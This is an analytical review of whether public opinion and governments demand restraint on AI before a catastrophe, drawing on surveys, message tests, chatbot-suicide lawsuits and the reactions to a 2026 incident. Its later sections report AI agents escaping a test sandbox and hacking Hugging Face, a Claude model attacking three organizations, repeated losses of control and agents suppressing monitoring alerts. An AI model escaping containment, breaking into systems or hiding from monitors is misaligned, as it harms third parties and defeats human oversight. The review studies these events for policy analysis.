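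Ranking healthcare above extinction can also be reasonable. Someone may think that people suffering now have a stronger claim to help, or that nobody knows how to spend the money usefully. Coleman and colleagues didn't examine either belief in detail. In one survey, 92% said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But a person can want much more done about extinction and still see little point in acting personally. In another survey, people rated how able different groups were to make a meaningful difference. Governments scored highest, at 5.8 out of 7, and typical citizens lowest, at 3.0.

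## The argument that abstract AI catastrophes will not mobilize restraint

In Coleman and colleagues' surveys, people thought governments could do far more than ordinary citizens to prevent extinction. But elected governments often wait for voters to press them, and some writers expect that pressure over AI will come too late.

Jonathan Wiener set out the general argument in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*. Societies can learn to manage ordinary shared problems such as overfishing, because they see the damage and then organize to limit it. They can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens only once. Wiener therefore expected the public to neglect such dangers, for lack of examples and because of numbing, and expected experts to worry about them more than the public does. Writers on AI safety, among them the researcher Andrew Critch, have taken up the same concern. Applied to AI, the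 argument runs as follows:

1. People demand restraint when a harm is vivid, when they remember it and when it has identified victims.
2. An AI catastrophe has none of these features before it happens.
3. Governments and developers accept restraint only if the public demands it.
4. So restraint will come too late.

The conclusion also assumes that no smaller AI disaster will create demand for restraint first. The *Exxon Valdez* spill was severe enough to prompt a law, but not so severe that it prevented people from responding. If AI causes harm on that scale before it causes a catastrophe, restraint could still arrive in time.

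### How much of this the psychology supports

The experiments bear mainly on the claim that demand depends on vivid, remembered harm to identified people, and the strength of the evidence varies widely across these features. It is weakest for identified victims, whom people in large replications helped about as much as statistical ones. Vivid images sometimes have a huge effect, as the photograph of Alan Kurdi did, but *The Day After* hardly changed what Americans wanted their government to do. The evidence is strongest for memory of a recent harm. Americans buy more flood insurance after a flood, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill led Congress to pass a long-delayed law.

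Even this evidence shows only that recent harm raises demand. The argument depends on the stronger claim that demand stays low without recent harm, and nuclear weapons are a counterexample. In 1982, some polls found that as many as eight in ten people supported a nuclear freeze, although no country had used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Identifiable victims do not guarantee demand either. Many Americans can name someone who died in a car crash, yet Americans ranked car crashes below human extinction when Coleman and colleagues asked them to order their priorities.

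Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, reply that nuclear war was never abstract in the way an AI takeover is. Nuclear bombs had already destroyed two cities, and in 1983 many millions of people still remembered the bombing of other cities in the Second World War. This is a fair point, but it weakens the premise. If memories of a war 38 years earlier can make a far larger war seem real, memories of smaller accidents with AI or other technologies might do the same for an AI catastrophe.

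Nobody can remember an AI catastrophe or list its dead before it happens, so part of the second premise is true by definition. The premise is weaker on vividness, because films have shown hostile machines for decades. The victims aren't entirely anonymous either, because anyone who believes a warning of extinction expects to be among them. Psychic numbing adds less to the argument than it seems to, because people who respond about equally to a thousand deaths and a billion may still respond strongly to both.

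The claim that restraint needs public demand is about politics and does not rest on these experiments. Trippenbach and colleagues defend a version of it for the United States, citing research by the political scientist Jason Barabas, who found that elites and institutions mostly determine policy on issues the public pays little attention to. They expect lobbying by technology companies and the Trump administration's preferences to favour faster development if the public stays quiet. But the same research suggests that elites who want restraint can get it without much public pressure, and Logan found that military professionals were more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons. Governments have sometimes accepted limits on a technology before it had killed anyone.

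### Which messages people choose

Trippenbach and colleagues also tested whether warnings of extinction move people to act. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would make people most likely to take actions such as signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

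Each respondent answered 15 questions. In each one they saw four messages drawn at random and picked the most and the least compelling, so they saw each message about three times on average. A message scores zero if respondents pick it as the most compelling as often as they pick it as the least compelling.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, inequality and mental health did worse, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, but in the full results it was the worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

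Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people respond to harms they can relate to their own lives, but their results only partly fit this. Few respondents can have experienced weapons of mass destruction, yet that theme did better than inequality and mental health, which many people live with. One mental health message was a short first-person story about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the speaker doubt reality. This vivid story about one person did so badly that it pulled the whole theme below zero, which fits poorly with the premise that vividness creates demand.

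Ranking is also limited because some message must always come last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a message about jobs would persuade 30 people in 100 to sign a petition and one about extinction would persuade 28. Respondents who can tell which moves them more will tend to pick the jobs message, and they would do the same if the extinction message persuaded nobody. The method measures the order and relative strength of messages, but it can't show whether any of them works, because there was no control group and nobody had to sign anything.

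Participants in the focus groups cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs, the theme with the highest score, may therefore produce little political action.

The paper is also openly a work of advocacy. Two of its four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which had already published a report on which AI concerns might engage the public. The others work for Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. The researchers say that warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they had some reason to hope that the extinction messages would do well, and to their credit they reported the opposite. But the result also supports Seismic's strategy of campaigning on everyday harms. The researchers wrote the messages themselves, and three different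 sentences about extinction might have scored better.

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail partly because people avoid reminders of their own death. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that such reminders make people defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world. They admit that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants repeated one of the theory's classic experiments, in which thinking about death strengthened people's preference for a writer who praised their country over one who criticized it. The laboratories couldn't reproduce the effect, whether or not the original researchers had advised them. This makes the theory a weak basis for predicting that the public will turn away from warnings about AI, although its defenders dispute the analysis and one failed experiment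 doesn't refute a large literature.

Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence from Google searches is more useful. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk to pandemics and nuclear war, but remained very low overall. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose amid news of chatbot-linked suicides. They accept that searches are a rough and volatile measure of public attention.

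### Headlines and a lecture

If people defend themselves against thoughts of extinction, reading about extinction should leave their concern unchanged or reduce it. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested something close to this in three preregistered experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits.

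Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about it. They did not reduce concern about present harms such as bias and misinformation, as critics of the extinction debate had feared they would. Participants were still much more worried about the immediate harms, which agrees with the ranking of messages. So abstract warnings can raise concern about catastrophe, at least for the length of a survey, but that concern starts from a lower level. The experiments measured worry and did not test whether worried readers would act on it.

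Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, studied people who listened to the argument for an hour. In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put common objections to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. Attendees were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies went ahead largely unimpeded.

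Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which exaggerates the change. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and the middle ones were 20 points wide, so a small movement near a boundary can shift the median by 20 points. Most people (61%) gave the same answer both times, while 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

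Before Soares spoke, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with only about 40% in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates. Soares also helped write the study, and some people may have felt they ought to report more worry after hearing the talk. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later, when much of the effect might have faded.

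Of the 15 people who had previously heard little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, though they had no disaster to remember, and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. With groups this small the contrast is only suggestive, but it is what one would expect if people were responding to arguments that were new to them.

### The warnings and polls of autumn 2026

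A much larger, unplanned test came in September 2026. According to *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026), a researcher left Anthropic, a leading AI company, over concern that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of such an event within a decade at more than 10%. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, called for slower development, as did Elon Musk, while President Trump played down the danger. No AI system had caused mass deaths, but OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test that summer and hacked another company, so the warnings had some basis in recent events.

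In the following weeks, several organizations polled Americans about the danger. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults, in which 17% called the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity "almost certain", 20% "significant" and 26% moderate, 63% in total. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

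The wording matters a great deal, because someone can agree that AI "could potentially" threaten survival while thinking it very unlikely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken before the warnings, in which 27% said that AI was *likely* to cause extinction. Some answers probably express alarm more than a considered forecast. The median American in Coleman and colleagues' survey put the chance of extinction from all causes within a century at 5%, which is hard to reconcile with one in six calling destruction by AI almost certain.

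These polls don't fit Wiener's expectation that experts would worry more than the public. As Kestin and Soares note, a 2023 survey of AI researchers found a median estimate of 5% for the probability that AI causes human extinction or severe disempowerment. That survey is three years old, and a probability isn't directly comparable with a label such as "significant". Still, the public doesn't seem complacent compared with the researchers, even if people in some laboratories are now much more worried.

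Pollsters also asked about restraint. Besides the polls already described, Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. The questions offered different choices:

| Poll | What it asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | AI is "good enough" and development should pause, or development should continue for its benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
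| Reuters/Ipsos | Whether slowing AI development would be good or bad | 55% good, 13% bad |
| AP-NORC | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | What AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop until someone can evaluate safety, 47% slow down |
| Quinnipiac | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

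Support was highest for safety standards, which few people would oppose in principle, and lower for stopping. CBS likewise found that Americans wanted AI development to slow but not to stop. Yet even when Politico's question reminded people of the benefits they might lose, more of them supported a pause than carrying on.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that people demand restraint only after vivid harm to identified victims. They are weaker evidence that the warnings changed anyone's mind, because most of the questions have no earlier results for comparison. Where earlier results exist, the change is small. Reuters/Ipsos found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier, and the latest poll had a margin of error of three points. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different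 from March.

Support for restraint was also high long before September. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo 4.2026* (2026), a digest by an advocacy group, cites an August 2023 poll in which 72% of American voters preferred to slow AI development. Differences in question wording make comparison with 2026 polls risky, but there is no sign that the public needed the warnings in order to support restraint.

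British surveys also suggest that concern about AI can grow without a catastrophe. Before the September warnings, YouGov surveyed 1,287 adults and found that 75% were concerned that AI could eventually threaten humanity, with 29% of all respondents very concerned. After the warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing. Concern had also risen earlier. In 2016, only 5% of Britons named robots or AI when YouGov asked for up to three likely causes of human extinction. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) describes a sudden ten-point rise in 2023, a year of rapid progress in chatbots and prominent warnings, but no catastrophe.

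In the United States, concern about AI has diverged by ideology. Between 2023 and 2026 the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely moved, from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Numbing and availability don't explain this difference, because neither group had seen a catastrophe or could name its victims. People may be taking cues from politicians they trust, including a president who dismisses the danger. Trust in party leaders may therefore affect support for restraint more than the lack of victims does. Even so, 60% of Trump voters in the Politico poll saw at least a moderate risk and 44% favoured a pause.

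### Belief, salience and votes

A person can believe that AI threatens humanity without doing anything about it. In the June poll that Jain described, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Overall, 25% of voters thought extinction was likely but did not name AI as one of those issues.

About 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two issues. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction ranked AI that highly, compared with about 5% of everyone else. These figures are approximate because of rounding, but belief in the danger seems to have been only weakly related to treating AI as a priority.

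The phrase "Don't care" in the poll's title goes too far, because a voter struggling with rent may care about AI and still list prices and housing first. A top-two list has the same limitation as the message test, since one concern can rise only if another falls. The results differ when people rate goals separately. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports from the AP-NORC survey that about eight in ten Americans called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. In the message test a year earlier, jobs had come first and existential risk last. The later poll came after the September warnings and asked about control rather than extinction, and either difference might have affected the results.

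An obvious explanation for low salience is that people haven't experienced the danger. Jain thinks it will stay theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He cites the Supreme Court's decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which hurt Republicans much more than earlier polls had suggested. The same poll found that voters opposed a ban on automation in most industries except software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. An explanation based on experience fits the evidence on memory and doesn't require an identified victim, but the prediction about a future crisis is still untested.

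A competing explanation is that voters see little difference between the parties on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither party. Someone who wants restraint but sees no difference between the parties has no reason to vote on the issue, however frightened they are. If this is right, salience could rise as soon as one party took a clear position, even without a disaster. The polls can't separate this explanation from the one based on experience, and both may be true.

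Few of these surveys measured anything close to a vote. One in Public Citizen's memo found that 76% of voters, including 71% of Republicans, preferred a local candidate who supported regulating AI because its risks were so large. The question supplied a reason for regulation and mentioned no other issue, so the result is weak evidence of how people would choose between a candidate who agreed with them on AI and one who agreed with them on taxes. Research on disaster spending is discouraging, because American voters rewarded presidents for relief but not for preparedness. Ortutay and Sanders report that data centers became prominent in major races before the November 2026 midterms, but campaigns against local data centers aren't necessarily motivated by fear of a global catastrophe.

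Whether people would make personal sacrifices for AI safety is even less certain. Some pollsters did ask respondents to weigh safety against competitiveness. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to keep a lead over other countries, while 23% preferred the lead. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's version, 81% put safety above staying at the forefront of innovation and 14% did the reverse. But those losses would fall on companies or the nation as a whole, and respondents did not have to accept a higher tax or give up a tool they use at work.

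Restraint might also require agreement with rival countries, but voters are almost evenly split on international coordination. In May, a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters found that 51% favoured coordinating AI rules with other countries and 49% favoured acting independently. About six in ten Democrats wanted coordination, and about six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently.

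The polls are therefore a problem for the argument as it is usually stated, because majorities express concern and say they want limits before any catastrophe. They don't rule out a narrower version, in which few people care enough to punish politicians for ignoring them. But that version relies much less on the psychology of identified victims and numbing, which was supposed to explain why people would feel little concern.

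### Scenarios and films

Writers can respond to the lack of examples by inventing them. In 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI systems speed up AI research until they far exceed human abilities. In one of its two endings, the AIs wipe out humanity. If Tversky and Kahneman were right that one compelling story can make an unprecedented event seem probable, a month-by-month account like this could do the same for an AI catastrophe.

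Trippenbach and colleagues accept that *AI 2027* won attention in the media but doubt that it led to public action. They point out that people consistently underestimate exponential growth. A system that doubles its abilities every few months seems to do little for a while and then to do everything at once, so readers may find the later chapters absurd and dismiss the whole story. The bias is well documented, but they didn't test whether it affects readers of the scenario, and they offer no measure of how readers reacted.

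Evidence on availability suggests that both effects could occur. In Sherman and Cialdini's experiment, imagining an illness made it seem more likely if the symptoms were familiar and less likely if they were obscure. An AI that breaks into a company's computers is easy to picture, but swarms of microscopic machines that take people apart, an example Trippenbach and colleagues mention, probably are not. If that result holds up, warnings should describe dangers similar to things people already understand.

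Detail can also persuade people for a bad reason, as it did when adding an invasion to the story made forecasters think a diplomatic break more likely. It also gives critics something to attack. If a story names a year and nothing happens that year, some readers will conclude that the danger was imaginary, much as people relax after a hurricane turns away. But the failure of one scenario is little evidence against the others.

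Films raise a similar problem. *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* gave millions of people an easily recalled picture of machines turning against humanity, which most unprecedented dangers lack. Trippenbach and colleagues think this picture does harm as well as good, because it leaves audiences associating AI takeover with heroes and killer robots instead of policy. Viewers who know no robot army exists may feel entitled to ignore warnings about software. Ortutay and Sanders, however, describe loss of control as "once the stuff of science fiction" and now a more pressing concern, which suggests that films haven't prevented people from taking the idea seriously.

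Trippenbach and colleagues cite *The Day After* as having mobilized the public, but the surveys from 1983 support only part of that claim. A film about an AI catastrophe could have similarly mixed effects. Viewers might take it as a reason to slow down, or to make sure their own country builds the most powerful system first. Kisielius and Sternthal's hypothesis about vivid messages allows for either reaction, depending on which thoughts the film brings to mind.

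A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could randomly assign people to read *AI 2027*, a plain summary of the same argument or something unrelated, then ask them about the risk, their priorities and a specific policy, both immediately and a month later. This would show whether a story makes people want something done, as well as whether it makes the danger seem possible.

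## What has followed from identified AI victims and AI incidents

Polls and message tests record what people say about AI, but by late 2026 governments also had real events to respond to. Two teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots, and their families had told their stories in court and in Congress. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, had escaped from a test and broken into another company's computers, apparently without injuring anyone. If people demand restraint only after vivid harm to someone they can name, the deaths should have led to limits on AI and the break-in to very little.

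### Two deaths and the laws on companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024. He had spent months talking to a character on Character.AI, a service that lets people chat with invented personalities. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google, which had licensed its technology. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with her and several other families.

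Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT. His parents sued the company on 26 August. Three weeks later his father, Matthew, testified alongside Garcia before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican. In October Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner.

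States acted before Congress did. New York passed a law in May 2025 that requires companion chatbots to refer users who show signs of suicidal thoughts to crisis services. California followed in October 2025 with a law that Garcia had supported. It requires chatbots to make similar referrals and to remind children every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured users sue.

California's legislature had also passed a stricter bill. The law firm Kelley Drye (2025) quotes the bill's declaration that letting children use companion chatbots without adequate protections is a "reckless social experiment on the most vulnerable users". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on the day he signed the milder one, because he thought it might amount to a ban on children using such products.

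OpenAI also changed its product. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September 2025 that he was "encouraged" by the company's response to the Raines' lawsuit (Insurance Journal, *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms*, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, with stronger protections around subjects such as suicide.

This didn't end the lawsuits. In June 2026, the Florida attorney general's office sued OpenAI, accusing it of hiding serious risks while marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general. The eight states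 accuse OpenAI of designing an agreeable chatbot to win people's trust, and then reinforcing their delusions, giving them dangerous medical advice and helping some of them plan violence.

Most of these complaints concern harm to particular users, but some also address catastrophic risk. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), some of the states want to restrict the development of self-improving AI models unless the models can be shown to be aligned with human values. The Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes Idaho's complaint, in which the state alleges that the public now faces "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse".

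The demand about self-improving models is the clearest link between the chatbot cases and catastrophic risk. A court probably won't grant it, because the states sued under consumer protection laws, which mainly punish deception. A judge can more easily order a company to stop misleading customers than to stop building a kind of model it hasn't yet sold. A settlement could include terms that a judge would not impose. In August 2026 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, agreed to stronger child-safety measures as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. But those terms concerned children, and in a negotiation the states may give up the demand about self-improving models first.

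### The rise in searches for AI regulation

To gauge the public response to the deaths, Trippenbach and colleagues plotted worldwide Google searches for "AI suicide", "AI extinction" and "AI regulation" from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in April 2023, October 2024 and August 2025, when the press covered the deaths of an unnamed Belgian man, Setzer and Raine respectively. Searches for "AI regulation" rose noticeably only in August 2025.

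A named victim therefore can't be the whole explanation. Setzer had a name, a photograph and a grieving mother, but his story produced no comparable interest in regulation. Google scales these charts to their highest point, so a small rise in 2024 might not be visible, but any rise that year was clearly much smaller than the one in 2025. One difference is that many more people use ChatGPT than Character.AI, so more parents could imagine their own child in Adam Raine's place.

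*California AG to AI Industry* (Werner, 2025) describes a letter that Bonta and 44 other state and territorial attorneys general sent to 12 AI companies on 25 August about the risks their chatbots pose to children. Trippenbach and colleagues cite what appears to be the same letter as a sign of policymakers' interest in AI-related suicides. The attorneys general sent it a day before the Raines sued, so that lawsuit could not have influenced them, though Setzer's case may have.

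Trippenbach and colleagues explain the searches partly by availability, suggesting that Raine's story makes such deaths seem more common than they are. They didn't test this, and Pachur's findings on media coverage give some reason to doubt it. The explanation may also be unnecessary, since a parent can believe that such deaths are very rare and still want a law to prevent the next one.

The data end within weeks of the peak, so they can't show whether the interest lasted. They also can't show why people typed "AI regulation", since a worried parent, a student and an investor might each have different reasons.

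### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI agent had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software, and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the agent acted on its own. Anthropic also disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

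The political response began almost at once. By 23 July, members of the House of Representatives had unveiled a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California announced a formal investigation that month, and at the end of September Attorney General Bonta served the company with a subpoena (Bonta's office, 2026, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*).

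Hawley opened his own inquiry into OpenAI on 10 September. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the company's leadership decisions "reckless" and cited recent warnings about existential risk. *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (ABC News, 2026) reports that other lawmakers separately demanded information and that concern is growing in Washington about AI systems that elude human control.

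On 30 September Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue" AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley argued that developers should pay for the damage their systems do, saying "if you break it, you pay for it". Such liability would give companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents. It would work less well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to pay.

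The day before the hearing, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California under the state's computer-access law. It wants an order barring the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages.

California filed its own suit on 16 November. Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards, and he argues that the risk to critical infrastructure makes the company a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them.

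Bonta is also asking for civil penalties of $2,500 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The total depends on how the court counts violations. Bonta says OpenAI officials told his office the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents were one violation, the penalty would be $200,000, which would hardly matter to a company of OpenAI's size. If the court instead counted each customer OpenAI had misled, a million customers would bring it to $2.5 billion. The order to change OpenAI's practices is probably more important than the money unless the court counts by customer.

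European law already gave officials power over AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report, says that the European Commission's AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, announced this in October and said that AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control".

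In early December the European Commission said it was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, and the Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The table compares what the responses to the deaths and the break-in restrain, or would restrain if they succeed.

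| Response | Date | What it restrains | Bearing on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot laws in New York and California | May and October 2025 | How companion chatbots treat suicidal users and, in California, children | Very little |
| Eight states' suits | October 2026 | ChatGPT's design and marketing, and in some suits self-improving models | Direct, but only in the demand about self-improvement |
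| House "kill switch" bill | July 2026 | Any model the government judges too risky | Direct, if it becomes law |
| Nonprofit's suit | September 2026 | Unauthorized access to other people's computers | Some, because it covers one way that agents escape control |
| California's suit | November 2026 | Tests of dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and misleading claims about safety | Substantial, because it concerns loss of control |
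| European inquiries | October 2026 onwards | Failure to assess and reduce risks | Substantial, if the law covers internal tests |

The deaths led to laws now in force, which limit how a chatbot may treat its users but not how powerful a system a company may build. Although the break-in had no identified human victim, officials responded within days, and their proposals come closer to the dangers that writers on AI catastrophe worry about. None had become a binding limit by early December. That may change, because the break-in was then less than five months old, and California's chatbot law came about a year after Garcia's lawsuit.

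### Sequence and cause

A sequence of events does not show cause, and several of these responses might have happened anyway.

The Commission gained its power to fine AI developers on 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The EU had set that timetable in its AI Act in 2024, so the new power was not a response to the incident, although the incident gave officials something to investigate.

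California's chatbot bill also existed before Adam Raine died. Its sponsor introduced it in January 2025, but the lawsuit by Raine's parents may have helped it pass. The two days after the break-in were very little time to write the "kill switch" bill from scratch. If its sponsors already had a draft, the break-in was a chance to publicize it, as the *Exxon Valdez* spill was for existing oil spill bills.

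Other events may also have prompted these responses. Hawley began his inquiry in the month when AI researchers and executives were publicly warning of extinction, so he may have been responding to those warnings as much as to the break-in. The eight states sued less than three weeks before the midterm elections and two months after the Meta settlement, which had shown that coordinated suits against technology companies could succeed.

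A rough comparison with Anthropic's incident suggests that an incident alone doesn't determine the response to it. Anthropic's incident was similar in kind to OpenAI's and came to light the same summer. The Commission questioned both companies, but California sued only OpenAI, whose spokesperson complained that the company was being singled out. The difference in California's response might reflect the seriousness of the two incidents, what each company told investigators, or the many lawsuits OpenAI already faced.

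### Whether governments need a warning shot

Many people who worry about AI catastrophe expect governments to do little until an AI system causes serious damage. Some hope for a "warning shot", a harmful or alarming event short of catastrophe that prompts stronger safeguards. They usually cite as precedents the Chernobyl reactor disaster, which led to better nuclear safety standards, and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

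The launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, is a more interesting example because it hurt nobody. By October 1957 the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, a hydrogen bomb and a long-range missile, and most Americans had taken little notice. When the satellite passed overhead, they saw that a rocket able to launch it might also carry a nuclear warhead. Within a year Congress passed a law that put large sums into education. On this view, a warning shot works mainly by making people feel the importance of facts they already had, as a flood may do for homeowners who then buy insurance.

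But the Americans responded to Sputnik by speeding up their space program. An AI incident could likewise speed up AI development if politicians concluded that their country must get ahead of its rivals. At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

Fragmented news and the variety of AI's dangers might also weaken the effect of a warning shot. In 1957 Americans shared a fear of Soviet power, and Sputnik bore directly on it. People who worry about AI have different fears, such as unemployment, surveillance, harm to children and extinction. An incident that alarms one group may mean little to the others.

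In 2026 some writers on AI risk replied that concern had grown without a disaster, especially fast that year. They think people who seem indifferent are mostly not paying attention or don't understand the situation. If so, public statements and milder incidents could be enough to raise concern. Job losses might also create support for stopping AI, even if no system ever escaped human control.

They also argue that the usual precedents are a poor guide, because most politicians could safely wait for a reactor accident or a terrorist attack before acting. Their own lives were rarely at stake, but an AI catastrophe could kill them along with everyone else, perhaps with no smaller disaster first. A politician who believed this would presumably prepare for it as governments prepare for war, without waiting for the first attack. People who make this argument cite nuclear weapons, whose power governments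 understood before anyone had detonated one.

The nuclear example supports only part of the argument. The American and British governments took an untested weapon seriously, but they responded by building it. The United States and the Soviet Union both proposed nuclear disarmament in 1946, after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but could not agree on how to do it. So governments can act on an abstract danger, but they won't necessarily act with restraint.

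The dispute also depends on what counts as a warning shot. If a warning shot has to kill people, good evidence supports the reply, since most American voters already preferred slower AI development in 2023 and some governments had passed safety laws for advanced AI before the break-in. If any alarming incident counts, the break-in was a warning shot, and the growth in concern since July 2026 did not happen without one. People who say a disaster is unnecessary also count the break-in among the events that can help, so both sides accept that events matter and disagree mainly about how bad an event has to be.

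### How an incident can fail to help

An alarming incident can reassure people. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiments, people who read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions. OpenAI's account of the break-in gives some grounds for reassurance. The company says it published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. In October it said its review of other cases had found nothing close to the July incident. A reader could reasonably infer that a safeguard failed, the company noticed and the problem is now under control.

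Bonta's complaint supports a more worrying interpretation. Besides the 80 or more losses of control, he says that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped their sandbox. He also notes OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts. If he is right, the damage may have been small more because of what the agents happened to attempt than because of the safeguards. But someone who judges by experience may see even 80 failures with no known injury as a good record.

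Attention can also stay on the particular harm. A law that makes a chatbot refer a suicidal teenager to a crisis service may save lives, but it does nothing about an agent that escapes from a test. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with everyday harms, but they warn that reform could stall at age limits and parental controls, which might satisfy the public without giving governments any new ability to oversee AI. They also think companies could dismiss the concern as a moral panic.

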